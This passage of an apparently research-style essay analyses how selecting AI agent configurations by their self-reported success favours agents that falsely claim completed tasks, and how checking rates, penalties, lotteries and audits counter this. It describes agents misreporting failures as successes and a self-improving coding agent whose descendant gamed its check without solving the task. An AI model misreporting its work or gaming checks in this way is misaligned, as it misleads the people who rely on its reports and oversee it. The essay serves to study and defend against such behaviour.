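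Weaker models tended to have higher false-claim rates in *Multi-step SWE* but lower rates in OverclaimBench, so a selector would have to check which pattern holds in its own pool of agents.

### Keeping a record

Disqualification is more effective when one detected false claim counts against everything a configuration has reported. Suppose a selector checks 5% of claims, each independently, and removes a configuration if any check fails. A configuration that makes 20 false claims goes undetected with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the selector catches it 64% of the time. That detection rate is just enough for the exponential scores in the table at any cut-off. For normal scores, if 20 false claims raise the score by one standard deviation, the selector would have to check 6.6% of claims at the 10% cut-off and 13.5% at the 0.1% cut-off.

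Records are much less effective against a configuration that rarely lies, since one that makes two false claims escapes 90% of the time. It also gains less from lying, unless those two claims put it above the cut-off.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. Suppose the selector checks 5% of claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true claims it checks. A configuration that makes 100 true claims then has a 22% chance of disqualification, compared with 5% for one that makes 20. A single-strike rule is therefore hardest on the honest configurations that accomplish the most, so a selector with an imperfect check should probably confirm a flag before acting on it.

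Someone also has to decide when a modified agent keeps its old record. A developer could change one line of a disqualified configuration's prompt and enter the result as a new candidate, which would behave the same way but start with a clean record.

A record can also direct later checks. *State-Dependent Enforcement to Foster the Adoption of New Technologies* summarizes a 1988 result by the economist Harrington, who showed that regulators can enforce rules more efficiently by concentrating on firms with a history of violations. A violation then brings a firm closer scrutiny as well as a fine. A selector who doesn't want to lose a capable configuration over one false claim could keep it and check all its later claims, so that further overstatement would bring it no advantage.

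### Checking the finalists

Most candidates will be discarded whatever they report, so checking them achieves little. Suppose a selector has 100 candidates, ten places and enough time to check ten reports. If it picks reports at random, it checks 10% of the candidates. If it ranks the candidates first and then checks the ten finalists, it checks everyone who is about to get a place. At every cut-off in the table, a verification rate of 10% is far too low and 100% is enough.

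The same applies when each report contains many claims. With time for 200 checks, a selector could check two claims from each of the 100 candidates or 20 from each finalist. If a third of a configuration's claimed successes were false, two checks would find no false claims 44% of the time, and 20 checks would find none about 0.03% of the time.

The selector has to replace disqualified finalists with candidates from further down the ranking, because the honest ones may be there. If 60% of the top reports are inflated, filling ten places takes 25 checks on average instead of ten. Checking only the finalists also does nothing about false claims that the check can't detect.

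Economists have reached similar conclusions about contests between people. *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* (2010) shows that basing audits on contestants' initial positions or final ranking deters all cheating more efficiently than auditing everyone with equal probability. It also finds that the leader has more incentive to cheat when audits are rare, while the trailing contestant has more incentive when audits are common. *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* notes that the return to cheating depends on who else cheats, so the same contest could end up mostly honest or mostly dishonest. Giving the prize to the best performer who did not cheat reduces this problem. A selector of agents would do this by promoting the next honest candidate instead of leaving the place empty.

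Disqualifying finalists also discards some capable configurations. A selector who mainly wants finished work could instead re-rank the finalists by their verified results. But a configuration that made a false claim would then lose only the credit for that claim, so configurations that overstate their success could again reach the finals.

### Drawing lots

In these calculations, configurations have fixed reporting habits. The problem is harder if candidates know the selection rule and choose their claims to suit it. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, analyzed how to award a prize to one of several candidates based on their claims. Only the candidates know how valuable it would be to choose them. The person awarding the prize learns the winner's true value afterwards and can punish a false claim by taking back a fixed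 share of the prize. Their examples include a grant agency that can bar a dishonest winner from later grants and a firm that can dismiss a new employee.

If the highest claim wins, everyone claims the maximum. A poor candidate has almost no chance of winning honestly, so it does better by claiming the top value and keeping whatever share of the prize the penalty leaves. Average candidates then have to exaggerate to keep up, and eventually so do good ones. The claims no longer carry any information, so the winner is effectively random, even though every dishonest winner is penalized.

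The rule keeps candidates honest only if they expect to gain at least as much from honesty as from lying. Suppose a penalty takes back three quarters of the prize. A poor candidate who lies has a top candidate's chance of winning but keeps only a quarter of the prize, so the rule must give an honest poor candidate at least a quarter of a top candidate's chance of winning.

With enough candidates, the best rule under this constraint is a shortlist. Candidates state whether their value is above a certain threshold. Everyone who claims to be above it goes on the shortlist, along with a random fraction of the others, and the winner is drawn at random from that list. With ten candidates, values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a penalty of three quarters, the threshold is two thirds and about a quarter of the lower group is shortlisted. The winner's average value is then 0.67. Picking the highest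 claim would give 0.5, because everyone would claim 1, and picking the best candidate would give 0.91.

In this example, three candidates are enough to reach 0.67, and adding thousands more would not raise that figure. A larger pool lowers an honest poor candidate's chance of winning, so the top candidates' chances have to shrink in proportion. With fewer candidates, the best rule accepts only claims within a limited range, gives the prize to the highest, and breaks ties by lot. Limiting the range reduces what a candidate can gain by exaggerating.

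The penalty in this model can also be an expected penalty. Taking back three quarters of the prize is equivalent to checking the winner with 75% probability and taking back everything if the claim was false. If the selector always checks the winner and can always take back the whole prize, it no longer has a reason to use the lottery.

A random draw works much less well when configurations have fixed habits, because they won't become honest in response to the rule. Suppose honest scores are normally distributed, half of the configurations always add one standard deviation to theirs, and the selector checks 80% of all candidates and disqualifies the overstaters it catches. Overstaters make up 83% of the configurations kept if the selector takes only the top thousandth, but 42% if it draws at random from the top tenth. The draw also lowers the average honest score of those kept from 2.9 standard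 deviations above the pool's average to 1.4. That is a large loss of capability, and checking the finalists would be a better use of the selector's effort. A random draw makes more sense when agents, or the developers who tune them, adjust their claims to the rule.

### Fewer checks than places

A selector may also have time to check only some finalists. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) derives the best rule for candidates who choose their claims. Candidates with very high claims win outright if they rank high enough for a place. Those with moderately high claims win outright only if they rank within the number of available checks. The selector uses its checks on randomly chosen winners, rejects any it catches lying, and gives out the remaining places by lottery. It never checks a losing candidate, because a loser has no place to take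 away.

Their example has three candidates, two places and one check, with values again spread evenly between 0 and 1. Choosing at random gives a total value of 1, and choosing the two best gives 1.25. Checking the highest claim and drawing lots for the second place gives 1.125. The best rule gives 1.223, or 89% of the possible improvement over chance. Under this rule, even the worst candidate wins a place about 35% of the time, which gives it a reason to be honest. The rule also depends on candidates not knowing each other's values, because one who learned that the others were both excellent would have a strong reason to lie.

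*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies a model without competition. Students report their own scores on a home exam, and the teacher can retest some of them. When the teacher can only take away a cheater's grade, the best rules set a minimum grade that anyone can have without a check, and retest students more often the higher the grade they claim. With a minimum of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the teacher retests 17% of the students who claim 0.6 and half of those who claim 1. A student who lies then gets 0.5 on average, no more than the guaranteed minimum.

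This makes the teacher overgrade the weakest students. Meir and colleagues prove that if some students deserve a zero, grading everyone accurately requires retesting everyone. A student with a zero has nothing to lose, just like the configuration that inflates its score only when it would miss the cut-off. But accepting a small error requires much less retesting. With the distribution of scores on the SAT, a US college admission test, retesting 20% of students keeps the average overgrading below 5% of the scale.

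Their result supports half of the shortlist rule, the guaranteed chance for candidates who make modest claims. It doesn't apply to the random draw, because students don't compete for grades in this model. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) finds a related principle for dividing a limited sum among people who each claim a high or low amount. The rule that gives a high claim the smallest possible advantage over a low one requires the fewest audits.

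All these rules rely on accurate checks. Meir and colleagues also found workable rules for noisy retests, but most of these rules sometimes give grades below zero. They conjecture that if losing the grade is the worst possible penalty, a teacher who wants honest reports can do no better than retest some share of the students and give everyone else full marks.

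## What happens over repeated rounds of selection

In the calculations so far, the selector chooses once from a finished set of candidates. Many searches instead keep the winners, make altered copies of them and select again, so a small advantage can grow over many rounds. It grows only if the members of the population differ, the differences affect which members survive or reproduce, and offspring inherit those differences. These three conditions go back to Darwin, and *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) applies them to research methods.

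Selection can increase overstatement in a single round if the first two conditions hold, but a lasting trend also requires the third. Suppose the retained configurations overstate by 10 points more than the original pool did. The next round starts 8 points higher than the last if their altered copies keep four fifths of that difference, and no higher if they keep none of it.

Pan and colleagues found almost no inheritance of report accuracy in their Contexto word game, but inheritance is probably much stronger when a reporting habit comes from text that the search copies, such as a prompt line asking for a confident summary. Overstatement can also persist through memory, because an agent may keep reusing a memory with an inflated grade.

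### A market for arithmetic

One experiment was designed to meet all three conditions. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that did arithmetic with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer it submitted, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors cost nothing, but each token (a word or part of one) the agent wrote cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, the model created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rule or how well they had done.

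Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that checked every claim and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that checked none. Every agent submitted an answer in every round, so each answer works like a claim of success. In the market with checks, a wrong answer left an agent 400 units worse off, four times what a right answer earned (*v* = 1, *k* = 4). Accuracy fell in the market without checks because working a problem out takes tokens, and across agents the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. In the model with independent traits, selection without checks still raises capability a little. It can lower capability when real work takes resources and making a claim takes almost none.

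Rewriting a prompt can also change a trait without any selection, for example if the model tends to add instructions to be careful. This effect is the second term of the Price equation. To measure it, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a control that removed two agents at random each round and copied random survivors. Accuracy in the control rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance, but rewriting may explain some of the improvement in the first market. The collapse in the second market went against any such tendency, so selection must have caused it.

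By the end, prompts in the second market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Strong selection had also removed most of the original variation. In eight of this market's ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control.

### Where new variation comes from

Once a pool consists mostly of one family, further change depends on what new behavior the search can produce. Overstatement is easy to produce because a model can write "confirm that the task is complete" in one step, and that line will raise reported success on every task the agent would otherwise have admitted failing. Zeng and colleagues' tests of grading quirks showed that one sentence can account for most of a large gain in score.

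Gains in capability are harder to find and to keep. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 searches that altered the prompts, tools or code around a fixed model for up to 20 generations. From the original agent to the final one, success rates changed by −2.2 to +6.6 percentage points, with a median of +2.1. All 16 final agents could do some tasks that the original had never managed but could no longer do others. One agent's success rate rose by 5.2 points even though it never completed ten tasks that the original had sometimes completed. Changes that helped separately could lose their value when combined. A search that develops new agents only from its top scorer may miss better options, since the highest-scoring agent did not produce the largest average improvement in any of the four pools tested.

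A selector's mistakes also accumulate, because later candidates inherit them. Zeng and colleagues estimate that 62% of the skills that looked better than the starting agent on a single attempt per task were worse, though the uncertainty is very large. *Position* (2026) removed the parts of a self-improving agent one at a time. Removing the test that each change had to pass before it was adopted did the most damage, because brittle changes piled up.

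A search may also produce less variety than its number of candidates suggests. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reports on 150 chains in which a language model repeatedly altered small programs. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the alterations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. A few of the 50 prompts tested kept producing new programs, so the wording of the prompt matters a good deal. The results may differ when a model alters agents' prompts instead of small programs.

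Some of the inventions will be ways around the check. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that improves itself by rewriting its own code. In one test, its task was to stop agents from writing as if they had used a tool when they had not, which is a form of overstatement. One of its descendants scored highly on the check without solving the problem. This was more common when the agent could see the check's code, which is a good reason to hide that code.

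### Two types of agent over ten rounds

The two agents from the first example show how quickly the effect of selection compounds. Type A completes 60% of its tasks and admits every failure (*p* = 0.6, *s* = 0). Type B completes 40% and reports half of its failures as successes (*p* = 0.4, *s* = 0.5). The pool starts with equal numbers of each. In every round, the selector replaces each agent with exact copies, in proportion to its type's expected score.

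A scores 0.6 per task and B scores 0.4 + 0.3λ, so the ratio of B to A changes in each round by a factor of

(0.4 + 0.3λ)/0.6.

Without checks, λ is 1 and the factor is 7/6. B's share grows from 50% to 54% in the first round and to about 82% after ten. Over those ten rounds, average reported success rises from 65% to 68%, while average real success falls from 50% to 44%.

| Claims checked | Score of B | Share of B after ten rounds | Average success rate after ten rounds |
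|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 82% | 44% |
| 6.7% | 0.60 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.55 | 30% | 54% |
| 20% | 0.40 | 2% | 60% |

(The penalty is 4. A scores 0.60 in every row.)

With a penalty of 4, B loses its advantage when the selector checks 6.7% of claims, but overstatement itself starts to lose points only at 1/(1 + *k*), or 20%. The thresholds differ because B is less capable than A as well as less honest. At 6.7%, each false claim still earns B two thirds of a point on average, just enough in total to offset the 20 fewer tasks it completes per hundred. Between 6.7% and 20%, B declines because it completes fewer tasks, but its false claims still earn points and slow the decline. In a pool of only A and B, capability and overstatement have a correlation of −1, and the earlier formula for correlated traits also gives 6.7%.

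The difference matters as soon as new variants appear. With 10% of claims checked, overstating still raises an agent's score at either level of capability. An honest version of B would score 0.40, compared with B's 0.55, and a version of A that reports half of its failures as successes would score 0.70, compared with A's 0.60. If one A in a hundred began overstating this way, its descendants would outnumber the honest A's after about 30 rounds. A developer who stopped after ten rounds would see capability rise and overstatement fall, and might well conclude that checking 10% of claims was enough.

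### An early lead tends to last

If new variants keep appearing and λ is positive, selection for capability weakens as agents in the pool report more of their failures as successes, because the weight on *p* is 1 − *s*λ. Selection for overstatement also weakens as agents fail less often, because the weight on *s* is (1 − *p*)λ.

The case without checks has an exact solution. Suppose the two traits are independent, new variants keep both standard deviations constant, and each round changes the averages only slightly. Then *p* rises in proportion to (1 − *s*)σp² and *s* rises in proportion to (1 − *p*)σs². Dividing one by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays the same from round to round:

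[(1 − *s*)/σs]² − [(1 − *p*)/σp]².

Each bracket is a trait's distance from its maximum, measured in standard deviations. Because the difference between the squares never changes, the trait that starts closer to its maximum stays closer and reaches it first. That trait also grows faster in the first round.

Repeated selection can have opposite results depending on how good the first agents are. In the earlier example pool, the average false-claim rate is 0.5 and the standard deviations are 0.1 for *p* and 0.2 for *s*. If the average success rate starts at 30%, *p* is 7 standard deviations from its maximum and *s* is only 2.5. By the time the agents report every failure as a success, their success rate has risen to just 35%. Every agent then reports 100% success, so selection can't raise their actual success rate any further. If the success rate starts at 80%, it reaches 100% while the false-claim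 rate rises only to 70%. The outcome changes at a starting success rate of 75%, the same threshold as in the single-round calculation.

Real pools won't follow these paths exactly, because variation shrinks near a limit and improvements in capability usually get harder to find. If the search produces new ways of reporting more readily than new abilities, σs is larger relative to σp, and the agents have to start out even more capable for selection to favor capability over overstatement.

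Checking claims prevents selection from reaching a point where capability stops improving. If the selector checks 10% of claims with a penalty of 4, λ is 0.5 and capability always keeps at least half of its weight in the score. Agents that start with a 30% success rate reach 58% by the time they report every failure as a success, and they keep improving after that.

### Laboratories that publish to survive

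Smaldino and McElreath simulated repeated selection in a population of 100 research laboratories. A lab picks a hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true, and tests it. Labs can publish only positive results, and each new finding earns 1 point. Every lab has an 80% chance of confirming a true hypothesis. Its chance of wrongly confirming a false one depends on its effort *e* (earlier the symbol for luck), which runs from 1 to 100:

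0.8/(1 + 0.2*e*).

Careful work also takes longer. In each time step, a lab starts an investigation with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*.

After each step, the oldest of ten randomly chosen labs closes. The highest-scoring lab in another random group of ten then founds a new lab, which inherits its methods with occasional small changes. Nobody in the model cheats or tries to game the system.

All labs start with an effort of 75, which gives them a false-positive rate of 5%. These formulas imply that such a lab publishes about 0.08 new findings per step, 64% of them true. A lab with minimum effort has a false-positive rate of 67% and publishes 0.68 findings per step, 12% of them true. It publishes almost nine times as much, and in the simulations effort fell to the minimum, as expected.

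Smaldino and McElreath then added replication, in which labs repeat published studies. A lab earned half a point for each replication, whatever the result. The original lab gained 0.1 points if its finding held up and lost 100 if it did not. In one set of runs, replications started at 1% of investigations, and labs could evolve to do more. In two others, the rate was fixed at 25% or 50%. Effort fell more slowly at these higher rates, but it still fell to its lowest level.

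### Why a penalty of 100 was not enough

This seems to contradict the threshold of 1/(1 + *k*). A false finding earns 1 point and a failed replication takes away 100, leaving the lab at −99. So *k* is 99, and checking 1% of findings should be enough.

But 25% and 50% are shares of the labs' work, while *v* is the chance that somebody checks a particular finding, and the labs choose what to replicate from as many as a million published results. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, derive an approximate formula for a similar model. The chance that anyone replicates a finding while its lab is still active is half the number of replications each lab carries out in its lifetime, divided by the number of published results per lab. (It is half because the average finding appears midway through a lab's life.) In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, a lab lasts about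 100 steps, and there are 10,000 published results per lab. If half of a lab's investigations are replications, it carries out between 31 and 50 of them, so *v* is roughly 0.2%, well below the threshold. This estimate is rough because the million results include replications, and counting each hypothesis only once could raise *v* to around 1%.

Replications are also poor checks. Even a true finding fails to replicate 20% of the time, so with a penalty this heavy it would be worth nothing on average once *v* reached 5%. Because the labs check each other, the checks get worse as effort falls. A replication exposes 95% of false findings when labs are careful but only a third when effort is at its minimum, which raises the threshold from 1.05% to 3%.

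Low effort has a further advantage that the threshold doesn't account for. When *v* is at the threshold, false findings earn nothing on average, but a lab with minimum effort starts 60% more investigations than one with an effort of 75. Both labs are equally likely to confirm a true hypothesis they test, so the lab with minimum effort also publishes 60% more true findings. At the starting level of effort, *v* has to reach about 1.2% before selection favors more effort.

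Smaldino and McElreath attribute this to luck. They compared careful labs, with an effort of 75, to careless labs, with an effort of 15, without letting the labs evolve. With enough replication, the careful labs could have the higher average score, but the highest individual scores still belonged to careless labs that had escaped a failed replication. A rule that copies the best of ten labs depends on those top scores, so it can still favor careless labs that get lucky when checks are rare, even if the penalties are huge.

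### An error in the code

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its published description. The programmer finished a first version before looking at the original code. Four of the five sets of results matched the original, all except the one in which labs could evolve to replicate more. In the original, replication rose slowly from 1% to 8% of investigations, which Smaldino and McElreath attributed to weak selection.

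Because of a bug, the original program always used the starting replication rate of 1%, so a lab's own rate could change without affecting what the lab did. The rise to 8% came from random changes that could not take the rate below zero.

In the corrected version, replication rises to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then declines. It rises because, leaving penalties aside, a replication always earns 0.5 points, while a new investigation earns a careful lab only 0.125 on average. But a hasty replication earns as much as a careful one, so effort keeps falling. Once labs wrongly confirm about 47% of false hypotheses, new investigations again earn more than replications, and labs replicate less.

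Smaldino and McElreath's conclusion still holds, since effort still collapses. The corrected result is also a warning to anyone who pays for checks, because selection favors fast checkers if nobody examines the quality of their work.

### When careful work produces more

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a lab's only gain from effort is fewer false positives, and that means fewer publications. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, a lab that works harder also chooses better hypotheses. In their main example, the chance that a hypothesis is true is 1% with minimum effort and approaches 25% as effort increases.

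This reversed the outcome. Effort rose, and false positives fell close to the lowest rate the methods allowed, even without replication. When every lab could effortlessly get hypotheses with a 25% chance of being true, standards collapsed as before. Good hypotheses help only if labs have to work for them, because labs that cut corners then test worse hypotheses and find less to publish.

The low-effort outcome also remained stable, so a population could end up in either state depending on where it began. Replication made the good outcome easier to reach, but only when the replication rate was fixed. When labs could choose how much to replicate and failed replications carried a very large penalty, they evolved to stop replicating.

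Stewart and Plotkin use a single trait for the effort a lab puts into choosing and testing hypotheses. A lab therefore cannot choose carefully and then test carelessly, though doing so would presumably be the most successful strategy. For agents, the closest equivalent is the instruction to run the tests before reporting, which can improve both the work and the report. The advantage disappears if a rewrite of the instructions can keep the tests and drop the honest summary.

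The good outcome also depends on each new lab differing only slightly from its parent. In Stewart and Plotkin's example, a careful lab publishes at most about 0.3 findings per step, while a minimum-effort lab labels every hypothesis true and publishes one finding per step. Without replication, the minimum-effort lab would easily win, but it never appears in a careful population because small reductions in effort lead to slightly fewer publications. A model that rewrites an agent's prompt can change the agent from honest reporting to claiming success every time in a single edit, so a population of careful agents would be much less secure than a population of careful labs.

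### Journals, funding and audits

Two other studies changed the conditions labs work under. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, dropped the link between effort and output, so carelessness no longer saved time, and let each lab's false-positive rate evolve directly. They then tried better peer review, which blocks false results from publication, but it did little unless it was nearly perfect. The selection model predicts this, because refusing to publish a false result is a check without a penalty (*k* = 0), and such a check has to cover every claim to work.

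Publishing negative results also made little difference until journals published them almost as readily as positive ones. A developer could similarly give an agent partial credit for admitting failure. If an admission earns *a* points, false claims stop scoring higher than admissions, on average, once the selector checks a fraction *v* = (1 − *a*)/(1 + *k*) of claims. With a credit of *a* = 0.2 and a penalty of *k* = 4, the selector has to check 16% of claims instead of 20%. But success then earns less relative to failure, which weakens selection for capability.

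Very good peer review kept many false findings out of the published literature, but it did not improve the labs, because those that submitted the most still published the most and so still spread their methods. A developer who filters out agents' false claims before customers see them, but keeps copying the agents that claim the most, should likewise expect the filter to improve what customers see without improving the agents.

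The rules for funding made a larger difference. Giving grants at random was hardly better than giving them to the labs with the most publications. A lottery that excluded labs with high false-positive rates worked much better. Even excluding only labs with a rate above 30% often cut the share of false findings by 60%. The effect was weaker when grants were large, because a few early successes could support a lab for a long time. Smaldino and colleagues assume that funders can see each lab's false-positive rate. For agents, selectors would have to measure *s* on tasks with known results. This is possible, but it requires the kind of checking that selectors who rely on reports are trying to avoid.

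*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) added audits to Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. An auditor examined a lab's entire record and closed the lab if its false-positive rate was in the worst third. Without audits, 0.2% of runs avoided the collapse. Auditing 1.35% of papers raised that to 71%, and auditing 1.94% raised it to 95%.

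Most of the benefit in these figures came from the assumption that a lab, its parent and its offspring all increase their effort after the lab is audited, rather than from disqualification. Agents with fixed habits would not react to a relative's audit. Still, a developer who knows which configurations descend from which can get a similar effect directly. If an audit traces false claims to one line in a prompt, the developer can delete that line from every configuration that inherited it.

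### What differs between labs and agents

Agents most resemble the simulated labs when honest work takes a lot of time or tokens. An agent that skips its tests finishes sooner and uses fewer tokens, so selecting for completed jobs per hour or per dollar favors skipping tests, even if false claims earn no credit. The decline in replication quality could also recur among agents. If a system chooses its reviewers from the same population and rewards them for the number of reviews they finish, it may end up with reviewers that approve work without reading it.

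Developers can check results much better than the labs could. They can store the full record of every run and repeat a task at modest cost, without having to choose from a million old results. They can also check a configuration before copying it, whereas a careless lab may have founded several others before a replication of its work fails.

A developer can also store a configuration unchanged, whereas a lab's methods change with each new generation. Every few rounds, the developer can run an early version on the same independently graded tasks as its descendants. If reported success has risen since the early version but graded success has not, the search has been selecting for overstatement or luck, and the developer can go back to the last version that improved on graded tasks.
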